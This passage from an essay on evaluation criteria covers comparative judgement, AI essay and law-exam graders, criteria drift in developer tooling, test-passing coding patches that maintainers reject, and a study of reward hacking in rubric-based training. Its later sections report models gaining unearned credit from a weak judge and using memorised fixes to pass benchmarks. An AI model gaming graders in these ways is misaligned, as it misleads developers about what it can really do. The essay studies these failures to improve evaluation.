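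In one test, comparative judgement without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.72, and its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures than those from the adaptive version. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and the software developers' remedy. Digital Assess, the company behind one adaptive system, made its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgement for schools, stopped developing its own adaptive scheme.

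The dispute is more about the reliability figure than about comparison itself. A sounder check is to have two independent groups judge the same essays and correlate their scores. No More Marking's *Reliability*, a guide for researchers, calls scale separation reliability "contentious" and recommends reporting this correlation as well. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, note that a related measure, split-halves reliability, is also widely used.

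### AI judges and children's essays

No More Marking now has AI models make most of the comparisons in some of its assessments. Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment*, written a year after the company introduced AI judges, reports that two people judging the same pair of creative essays agree about 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agree with people 82 to 83% of the time. The AI judges agreed with one another more than people did. When the company split schools between human and AI judges, the correlation between pupils' successive scores was similar in both groups. In Australian schools, the AI scores also showed the expected pattern of children's writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly.

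After each assessment, Christodoulou, the company's director of education, reads the essays on which people and AI disagreed most. She found that most of the large disagreements came from people pressing the wrong button or being put off by poor handwriting. In those cases, the AI's choice matched what the markers wanted better than their own recorded choices did.

These are a company's results for its own product, and they leave some doubt about what the AI judges reward. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that a judge could be perfectly consistent while measuring only an essay's length. Older children tend to write more, so such a judge might also produce a plausible growth curve. The agreement with human markers is better evidence, but length may influence those markers too, and the article reports no comparison of essays of similar length.

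Christodoulou has also tried to think of ways to trick the AI judges into giving an undeserved top mark, and hasn't found one. This is somewhat reassuring for schools, where pupils get few attempts and don't see the judge's verdict on each draft, but less so for an optimisation loop, which can try thousands of variations on the same judge. The company says it still has to study gaming, unusual essays and effects on teaching. For now, people make 10% of the judgements, so that a person sees every piece twice. Ofqual says in *Principles of AI use in marking* that its rules don't allow AI alone to set a student's mark.

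### Rubrics and comparisons in law exams

Law exams are a harder test, because two opposite conclusions can both deserve full marks. Nagl compared eight ways of grading them, including model judges with rubrics and judgement in pairs, and concluded in his October 2026 review that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring a model's grades into line with human ones. In a study of 205 scripts from four American law exams, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a simple prompt. Asking it to compare scripts in pairs with the rubric brought no further improvement. On German exams, however, a grading scheme and a sample solution raised GPT-5's agreement with human markers but lowered GPT-5.1's.

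Comparison did much better than rubrics in JudgmentBench, a study in which practising lawyers assessed answers written at three levels of quality. The ranking from their pairwise choices correlated with the intended levels at 0.91, while the ranking from their rubric scores correlated at only 0.15. A model judge, GPT-5.4, also did better with pairs (0.38 against 0.20). Nagl calls this the strongest challenge to rubrics, but notes that the researchers had prompted a model to write answers that were better or worse in every respect. Real answers are often strong on one issue and weak on another, which an overall choice may hide. No one had first checked the rubrics against graded answers either.

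Nagl still recommends rubrics as the default, mainly because other people can check them. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for a grade, and a preference for one script over another doesn't include any. He thinks the evidence supports using AI judges with rubrics to give practice feedback, run benchmarks and assist examiners, but not to replace them. He discloses that he works on such judges and that the ratings of the eight methods are his own reading of uneven evidence.

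Nagl's review also describes a model judge that received the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish professional exam, and gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. With only three texts, it is hard to know whether the criteria omitted what mattered or the model misapplied them. He also found no study that tests whether AI graders give credit for a defensible solution that the rubric's author didn't foresee. That is Maya's situation, and German law forbids examiners to mark such an answer wrong.

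### Ranking without advice

Direct comparison has no written criteria, so markers can't leave one out, but the result doesn't show students what to improve. The student who wrote essay B learns that its strength is 1.44, between A and C, but not whether a clearer argument or better evidence would have raised it. A rubric at least shows which part is weak. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, found that rubrics improved students' work most when teachers explained them and students revised after feedback or self-assessment. An essay's rank also depends on which other essays are in the batch, unless markers include reference essays whose standard they already know.

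Training an AI system on overall preferences has a similar limit. Some of the studies of medical and science rubrics use a model's overall judgment as a point of comparison. The resulting score shows which answer won but not which quality made it win. If the judge prefers longer answers, the system's answers will grow longer, and developers will have no separate criterion scores to show them why.

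Sadler proposes that students judge many pieces of work as wholes and explain each judgment afterwards, so that criteria emerge from the judging. An expert setting criteria for an automated evaluator can do the same by choosing the better of two answers and then writing down why. As with the doctors' weights, though, the stated reason may not be the real one.

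## Developers grading model outputs: criteria that change during grading

Many software developers already work the way Sadler recommends. They read a batch of outputs from a language model, decide which are good, and use those decisions to work out what an automated check should test for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners do this and saw their criteria change as they graded. They called this change "criteria drift", a term later studies have adopted.

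All nine practitioners had built products on language models. The researchers gave them a prompt instructing GPT-3.5 to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Each practitioner had up to 40 minutes to put together automated checks for the model's answers on 100 tweets. One practitioner switched the task to analysing the tweets' sentiment.

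### How EvalGen chooses checks

The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool the researchers built. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Each check is either a short program, which suits rules such as a maximum number of entities, or an instruction to a model judge, which suits questions such as whether a description is accurate. Both kinds return a pass or a fail. While GPT-4 writes the checks, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen then keeps the check that best matches those grades.

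It measures the match with two figures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that fail at least one check. In this invented example, a developer has graded ten outputs and has two checks:

| Output | Developer's grade | No "#" sign | At most three entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | good | pass | pass |
| 6 | good | fail | pass |
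| 7 | bad | fail | pass |
| 8 | bad | fail | fail |
| 9 | bad | pass | fail |
| 10 | bad | pass | pass |

Three of the four bad outputs fail a check, so coverage is 75%. One of the six good outputs fails a check, so the false failure rate is 17%. EvalGen combines the two into an alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

2 × 0.75 × 0.83 / (0.75 + 0.83) = 0.79

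A harmonic mean is high only when both parts are high. If the checks failed every output, coverage would be perfect but alignment would be zero. Adding a check can raise coverage, but it can also raise the false failure rate, and it can't lower either rate.

Suppose output 10 confuses two people with the same name. It passes both checks because neither tests for that error. A thumbs-down doesn't record what was wrong with an output, so the hashtag check has only 50% coverage by itself, even though it may have caught every bad hashtag. Four of the nine practitioners wanted to grade each criterion separately.

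Shankar and colleagues also tried EvalGen on two other tasks, after two of them had graded every output. On notes extracted from 84 conversations between doctors and patients, EvalGen's three checks caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. On 100 product descriptions, its four checks caught 73% and wrongly failed 39%. An older tool that chose its criteria without human input used five checks on the first task and did no better, and used nine on the second and did worse. Drift probably doesn't explain EvalGen's errors here, because the researchers both graded the outputs and chose the criteria. Their criteria probably missed some of what they disliked, or GPT-4 wrote poor checks.

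### Adding criteria and reinterpreting them

In the main study, five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. This was awkward in EvalGen because they had to finish the process and start again.

The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a "proper noun" criterion and at first gave a thumbs-down to any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Another practitioner noticed that some outputs copied hashtags such as #justdoit, while others dropped the sign and named the company, Nike. The practitioner then had to decide whether an entity taken from a hashtag was acceptable without the sign, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

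Reinterpreting a criterion like this changes the measured quality of a check even if the check and the outputs stay the same. Suppose output 7 in the example lists "#Nike", and the developer now accepts this and regrades the output as good. Two of seven good outputs now fail the hashtag check, so its false failure rate rises from 17% to 29%. EvalGen's limit in the study was 20%, so the tool would now reject a check that it had previously accepted.

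At the end, the practitioners rated whether the checks matched their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria, but the data don't clearly support this. The five who added and reinterpreted criteria gave slightly higher ratings on average than the other four (4.0 against 3.5), although the lowest rating came from the practitioner who was unsure about the hashtags.

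Misread criteria also caused trouble. Two practitioners wanted no hashtags in the output. If a tweet mentioned Nike only as #Nike, one wanted the output to leave Nike out, and the other wanted it to list Nike without the sign. Both got a program that searched for the "#" character, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. Grading more outputs couldn't help when every candidate program misread the criterion in the same way.

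Eight of the nine were nonetheless pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. Most practitioners still added one or two criteria of their own. Their reaction to the suggestions fits the finding that people can often recognise their own way of judging even when they describe it badly. But it is easier to agree that "no hashtags" belongs on the list than to decide what it means.

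### Grading before the criteria are ready

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which practitioners need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria in advance. They doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare this to the courts, where judges keep refining a legal standard as new cases come in.

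Sessions of 40 minutes are too short to show that criteria never settle, and the researchers acknowledge that people had little time to revise them. Grading requires criteria and also helps people define them, but a rough criterion is enough to start, and people can improve it as they grade. Two practitioners graded some outputs before looking at any criteria, and one of them found rules that the prompt didn't contain. Another, who had started with the criteria, said that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

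Adding a criterion seems less worrying than changing an existing one. A developer who adds a criterion after seeing a new mistake has probably put into words a standard they already held. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to interpret. The original rule may have been too strict, or the practitioners may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 could manage. In the second case, the standard would depend on the system it was supposed to measure.

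### Drift, narrowing or noise

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues raise a similar doubt in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026). They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor, and five language models to write criteria in two rounds. In the first round, the writers saw only a prompt, such as a request for a hint on an algebra problem. In the second, they read three answers to the prompt and revised or added to their criteria.

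Some changes to the criteria corrected mistakes. For example, a dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them. But people and models also wrote criteria about features that the answers happened to have. After one answer began by saying that a product was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to state right away whether a product was ideal. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting in the first round, but in the second round the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8.

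Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. They leave open how much of the change was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to three particular answers. Their design couldn't separate the two, because everyone in a field read the same answers. The dietitians, for example, wrote 2.6 criteria each about asking the patient follow-up questions in the first round, but only 0.6 in the second. Reading the answers may have narrowed the dietitians' attention, or the answers may have already covered the point.

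Giving each group of dietitians a different batch of answers would be more informative. If the groups still arrived at the same new criteria, the answers probably helped them state standards they already held. If each group's criteria reflected the quirks of its own batch, the answers had narrowed those criteria.

Researchers could also test the criteria on new answers, preferably from a different model. Experts who hadn't seen the first batch would judge each new answer as a whole, and the researchers would check whether the original or the revised criteria predicted those judgements better. If the revised criteria were better only on the answers that had prompted the revisions, they would be overfitted.

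Either test must allow for people grading inconsistently even when their criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one unchanged idea in both. The reliability of that idea's overall rating between rounds was 0.59. One person's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points out of 10 to count as a real change.

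The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance, and the weights people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity showed no detectable change. Despite its title, the study is therefore better evidence of noisy grading than of drifting standards. It also shows how repeating an item helps in interpreting other score changes. Between the rounds, the team tuned an AI system to the first ratings, and the ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. This is weak evidence of progress because the unchanged idea's rating rose by more.

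Noise can explain some changed grades in the EvalGen study, but not a practitioner's announcement of a new rule. Trying to be consistent can also make grades misleading. One practitioner twice gave a thumbs-down to an output they didn't think was bad, to match earlier grades.

Researchers disagree about when experts should see outputs. Szymanski and colleagues want them to write criteria first and then, if the budget allows, review outputs. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise asked scientists to state their criteria for AI-written papers at the start. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) let people refine criteria against outputs but recommend showing them varied tasks so that the criteria don't become too specific.

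In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners who, like the EvalGen group, discovered criteria gradually as they read. One asked whether the list would ever be complete. The researchers then built Attune, which starts from the data. A language model compares records in pairs, turns the comparisons into scores and derives criteria from the scores, and the user can edit all of these.

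This approach suits a fixed batch, such as the applications for one job, because the criteria only have to fit that batch. Developers who plan to apply the criteria to next year's outputs have more reason to worry about narrowing. They could write a first list before reading any outputs, keep it, and note which output prompted each later change. A colleague could then ask whether they changed "all" to "most" to correct a bad rule or to excuse a weak model.

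### Developers standing in for experts

Most of the EvalGen practitioners could judge the outputs themselves, since recognising a company's name in a tweet takes little expertise. In specialised fields, the people who can judge the outputs are often not the people building the system. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team handled this. At an American university in 2025, Szymanski spent 12 weeks on a three-person team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching.

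The developers first drafted criteria from online guidance but thought they were too generic. One estimated that criteria written without experts would score six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to about nine. The team therefore held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with a model judge's scores, and reworded criteria where they disagreed with the judge.

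The experts' job was to improve the criteria a judge used to score the chatbot, but they kept drifting back to what they wanted from the chatbot itself. They also made only minor edits, because they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see its effect on the scores. EvalGen, by contrast, showed practitioners how each check performed against their grades. One expert asked for something similar, and another wanted to see the criteria beforehand to have time to connect them with their own work.

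The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers with the finished criteria. The experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and justify every rating. This was too tedious, so the developers took over. They felt the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria, and they adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own.

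Their confidence may have been justified, but they could have tested it by grading some of the same conversations as the experts and comparing the results. This matters because outsiders and experts tend to look for different things. In the study of dietitians and teachers, lay people concentrated on clarity and layout, while experts used professional knowledge, such as how much fibre a breakfast cereal should contain. If developers miss a fault that an expert would notice, and then tune the judge to match their own grades, the judge will miss it too.

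The developers also began to change which criteria counted. When nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, they considered it unimportant and tried another that might distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This makes sense for comparing two systems, but a criterion that every answer meets today may still be essential. If the team drops a rule about protecting lecturers' confidentiality because no answer has broken it, the evaluation won't detect when a later version does. The study covered one small team, so it can't show how common such substitutions are.

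### Why people write vague criteria

Some people write poor criteria even though they know exactly what they want. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a July guide to testing AI coding agents, argues that people write vaguely because they rely on their own knowledge to fill in the meaning. "Uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a kit for building software on a company's product) seems complete to an engineer who knows what correct use looks like. A model judge that lacks this information will apply its own standard of correctness. If the model that wrote the code lacks the same information, the judge may well approve its mistakes.

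The guide contrasts "The code should use proper error handling" with a criterion that specifies which calls need protection, which errors the program should retry and how, and which it should pass on. It also recommends stating what counts as a pass or a fail and when the judge should skip the criterion. Such detail could have helped the two practitioners who disagreed about #Nike, since they interpreted "no hashtags" differently.

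A detailed criterion makes it easier for judges to agree, but it can still be wrong. For example, retrying after a network error is usually sensible, but a program that carelessly retries a payment may charge the customer twice. Adding detail also helps only authors who already know what they mean. The practitioner who hadn't yet thought about hashtags written without the # sign couldn't have written a rule for them.

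The guide tells developers to test the judge on five to ten real outputs they have already graded, because coding agents do things that nobody would think to put in a made-up example. It says that when the judge disagrees with the developer, the criterion's wording is almost always ambiguous. This advice comes from experience, without published measurements, and one of the guide's own examples is an exception. A small model judge couldn't reliably tell whether a project used the latest version of a software package, however the team phrased the criterion, so they had to write a program to compare the versions.

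Microsoft also advises treating a revised rubric as a new measuring instrument, which matters when criteria drift during development. Suppose 60% of a system's outputs pass under the "all proper nouns" rule. The developer relaxes the rule to "most", improves the prompt, and finds that 75% of the new outputs pass. If 72% of the old outputs also pass under the relaxed rule, the better prompt accounts for only 3 of the 15 percentage points gained.

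## Software patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

Criteria written in ordinary language leave room for interpretation, but programmers can write many of their criteria as tests, which are short programs that run another program and check the result. A computer applies a test the same way every time, so when bad code passes, the cause is usually a gap in the tests rather than a mistake in judging.

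Open-source projects publish their code, and anyone can propose a change, called a patch or pull request. The project's tests check whether the changed program works. A maintainer, one of the programmers responsible for the project, then reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

In one example from METR's *Research Update* (2025), a small study by a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, the task was to write a function that cuts text only between whole visible characters. Computers store some emoji as several symbols joined together, so a program that cuts text at a fixed position can split an emoji. In one of the 26 tests, the function receives "hello" with positions 0 and 3 and must return "hel". In another, it receives three emoji and must return only the second, a slice of pizza.

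Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote a function that did all this correctly, but METR judged the patch unfit to merge. The model had added unnecessary checks and written its own code for counting characters, although the project already had a function for that. The patch also had formatting errors and lacked adequate tests and documentation. Fixing it would have taken a person about 15 minutes.

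Tests usually leave out several things that maintainers care about:

| Quality | What a maintainer asks |
|---|---|
| Readability | Can another programmer follow the code? |
| Documentation | Do the instructions for users explain the new feature? |
| Fit with the codebase | Does the patch reuse existing functions and follow the project's conventions? |
| Test coverage | Does the patch come with tests that would catch a later mistake? |
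| Scope | Does it change only what it needs to? |

These qualities may not affect what the program does today, but maintainers care about them because they will have to repair and extend the code for years.

### Four patches that passed

METR took 18 tasks from two large projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and METR then ran the tests that the human author had written for the original patch. The model passed 38% of the time. METR's staff read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged none mergeable.

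This result is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the 15 rejected patches had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, reviewers would reject all four one time in 16.

| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Inadequate tests | 4 | 10 |
| Inadequate documentation | 3 | 8 of 9 that needed it |
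| Formatting or similar errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 | 7 |

Apart from the first row, the problems were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed, so in this small sample the test results gave little information about the other qualities. METR estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes of repair on average, a third of the time the developers had typically spent on a task.

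The reviewers weren't maintainers of the two projects, and the study didn't measure how strict they were. They might have rejected some of the human-written patches too.

### Maintainers review the patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) dealt with both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a human fixed it. The model's patch succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the human's fix and older tests of features that already worked.

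Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the problems. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models: 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests and counted the others as rejected. It didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from a model. It also told them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had properly asked the models to write any.

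The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Some rejections must therefore come from differences of opinion or a strict reviewer, so the AI may not be to blame for every rejected AI patch. The maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections of human patches were close calls.

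METR therefore divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%. The tests need no such correction, because every human original passes them. On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their acceptance rates before the correction and 24.2 points above afterwards. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages across the five models:

| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept |
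|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 100% | 68% |
| AI patches, uncorrected | 58% | 23% |
| AI patches, as a share of the human rate | 58% | 33% |

Maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. After allowing for noise in these decisions, METR concludes that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the passing AI patches.

The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. It is also based on only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between 16 and 30 points. There is therefore good evidence that a gap exists, but its size is uncertain.

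Some maintainers may also have recognised the originals, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. The human authors could usually revise their patches after feedback, while the models had one attempt. So METR doesn't treat the results as a limit on what the models could do, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the remaining problems.

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to solve the problem. All three occurred among patches that had passed, so the tests missed some functional errors as well as style problems. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

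METR also estimated how long a task takes a human when each model has a 50% chance of succeeding at it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests and 8 minutes if it means the maintainers would merge the patch. These figures involve some extrapolation, because most of the problems take a similar amount of time. All five models are more than a year old, and current ones may do much better.

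### Tests that reject correct solutions

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, which assumes that the tests were never too strict. It checked this assumption on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found far more faults when it looked at the problems that models struggled with.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems and keep 500. In February 2026, it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 82 of them (59.4%).

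In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of label in Python code. The human author's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests required a function with that name. The problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different one failed.

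In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. For example, a human patch to a mathematics library had fixed three faults in one function. The benchmark described only one of them but kept the tests for all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them by solving them as described, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option named `edit_only` that the description didn't call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from a later version of the software.

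Like OpenAI's model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some human fixes, because the projects' public code had ended up in the training data. Narrow tests make this memorisation a bigger problem, since they favour a model that has memorised the human's solution over one that produces a different one.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others cover so little that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI attributes much of the strictness to judging every possible patch with tests that a contributor wrote to check one particular patch.

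### Writing down the maintainer's standard

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to write explicit criteria for the wider standard that maintainers apply. It released the benchmark FrontierCode in June 2026 and a harder version, described in its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and criteria for projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours of work, including the time to build it.

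*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the benchmark's method, which version 2.0 largely keeps. Ordinary tests check what the code does, and automatic limits on the files and lines changed check its scope. A model judge reads the patch for readability and fit with the project. To check the agent's own tests, the benchmark runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there wouldn't have caught the fault.

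For complex tasks, a model can also adapt the reference tests to the agent's solution, for example by changing the name of a function. Correct solutions to the `get_annotation` problem would then have passed. But this brings back some of the uncertainty of model judges, because the model could change a test so much that it no longer catches a real error.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn the combined weight of the criteria they meet. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. A test of the program's output would have missed this, because users would see the same text either way. But if a developer later changed the function to save warnings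 in a file, only the first line would be saved. The patch therefore failed one of the maintainer's blockers.

### How Cognition checks the criteria

Each author first tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. If it passes, the criteria are too weak. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, and if that fails, the criteria are too rigid. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. Finally, the author writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, and other developers and a Cognition researcher review the task. This comes close to Sadler's test of criteria, because someone searches for poor work that would score well.

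Lu and colleagues also counted false positives (wrong solutions that pass) and false negatives (correct solutions that fail) in agents' attempts at the tasks. They report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a reduction in false positives and in another as a reduction in both kinds of error. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline, given what OpenAI found. More importantly, both error counts measure whether solutions are correctly judged as right or wrong, not whether they would be merged. To find out whether the criteria capture mergeability, other maintainers would have to review passing patches without knowing their scores, as maintainers did for METR.

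The 81% figure is for the first version of FrontierCode. Tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 have 43% more blockers, and each additional blocker is another chance to reject a good patch. If each blocker independently failed 2% of good patches, ten blockers would reject 18% of them and 14 would reject 25%. Cognition says it audited the new criteria more rigorously, which may have lowered the error rate of each.

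Version 2.0 also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions don't state but that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if the instructions report a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it counted tests for unstated requirements as faults. The two positions are compatible if an agent can reasonably infer the requirement from the code, but experienced programmers will sometimes disagree about what is reasonable to infer.

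When version 2.0 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the highest score in its comparison. Since failed patches score zero and no patch can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of the model's patches must have cleared every blocker and been mergeable by Cognition's standard. If those patches earned 90% of the available weight on average, the share would be about 55%.

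Version 2.0 separates models much more than version 1.1 did. The open model Kimi K3 trailed Opus 5.5 by about 10 points on version 1.1 and about 28 on version 2.0. But the new tasks also require larger changes in larger codebases, so stricter criteria may explain only part of the wider gap.

### Standards that FrontierCode leaves out

In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged. Some of these differences correct mistakes. For example, an AI agent auditing one task found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainer. But the criteria may be closer to what maintainers think they should accept than to what they do accept, much as Harries's doctors partly described an ideal way of deciding. Scoring the merged patches against the criteria would help show how far the criteria differ from what maintainers accept,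 and would provide a human baseline like METR's.

The maintainers also choose the tasks, so every patch addresses something the project wants. Outside the benchmark, a maintainer may turn down well-written code because the feature isn't worth supporting. The benchmark also doesn't test how a contributor responds to a review, although a patch with three small faults may be welcome if its author fixes them the same day. None of the six categories that Lu and colleagues list is specifically for documentation, though a maintainer could include it under code quality.

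Fixed criteria can also penalise a good idea that their author didn't foresee. An agent might trace a bug to its source in another file and fix it there, breaking a limit on which files it may change. Like Maya's essay, this patch could be better than the criteria allow for. The author's alternative solution guards against this problem only if it happens to take a similar approach.

These omissions would matter more if developers trained models on the score, since optimisation tends to worsen qualities that the score doesn't measure. Maintainers' standards may also change as AI agents write and review more code. METR says readability and documentation might matter less when agents do the repairs, but considers this somewhat unlikely because these qualities seem useful in any large project.

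## Training a model on medical and science rubrics: what the rubrics left out

Developers already train models on rubric scores, mostly in fields where no test can check a long answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the resulting rise in scores for medical and science answers was real improvement, and whether the judge or the rubric was at fault for the rest.

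They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and trained it on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. Each question came with a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question without seeing the rubric, and a judge model scored each answer by the weighted share of criteria it met. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average of the 16 and less likely to write ones like those below it. The model went through all the questions five times.

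To find the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers against the same rubrics, so that any difference in score came from the judging. To find gaps in the rubrics, they had such models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without.

They trained the model four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each field. On the original model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

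### Measuring false credit

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 questions it hadn't trained on. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at each check but not at the one before, because these reflect what the model has just learned. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject.

The patient with the stomach virus can serve as an example, with invented verdicts:

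| Criterion | Weight | Credited last time | Credited now | Panel models that reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a stomach virus | 4 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| Advises small sips of fluid | 6 | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |
| Lists warning signs | 7 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Advises staying home and not cooking | 3 | no | yes | 2 of 3 |

The new credit is worth 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 points. The 7-point criterion on warning signs is the only one the whole panel rejected, so the exploitation rate is 7/14, or 50%. The last criterion doesn't count as exploited because one panel model accepted it, which makes the measure conservative.

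With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21% in medicine and between 19 and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak judge as the 7-billion-parameter version.

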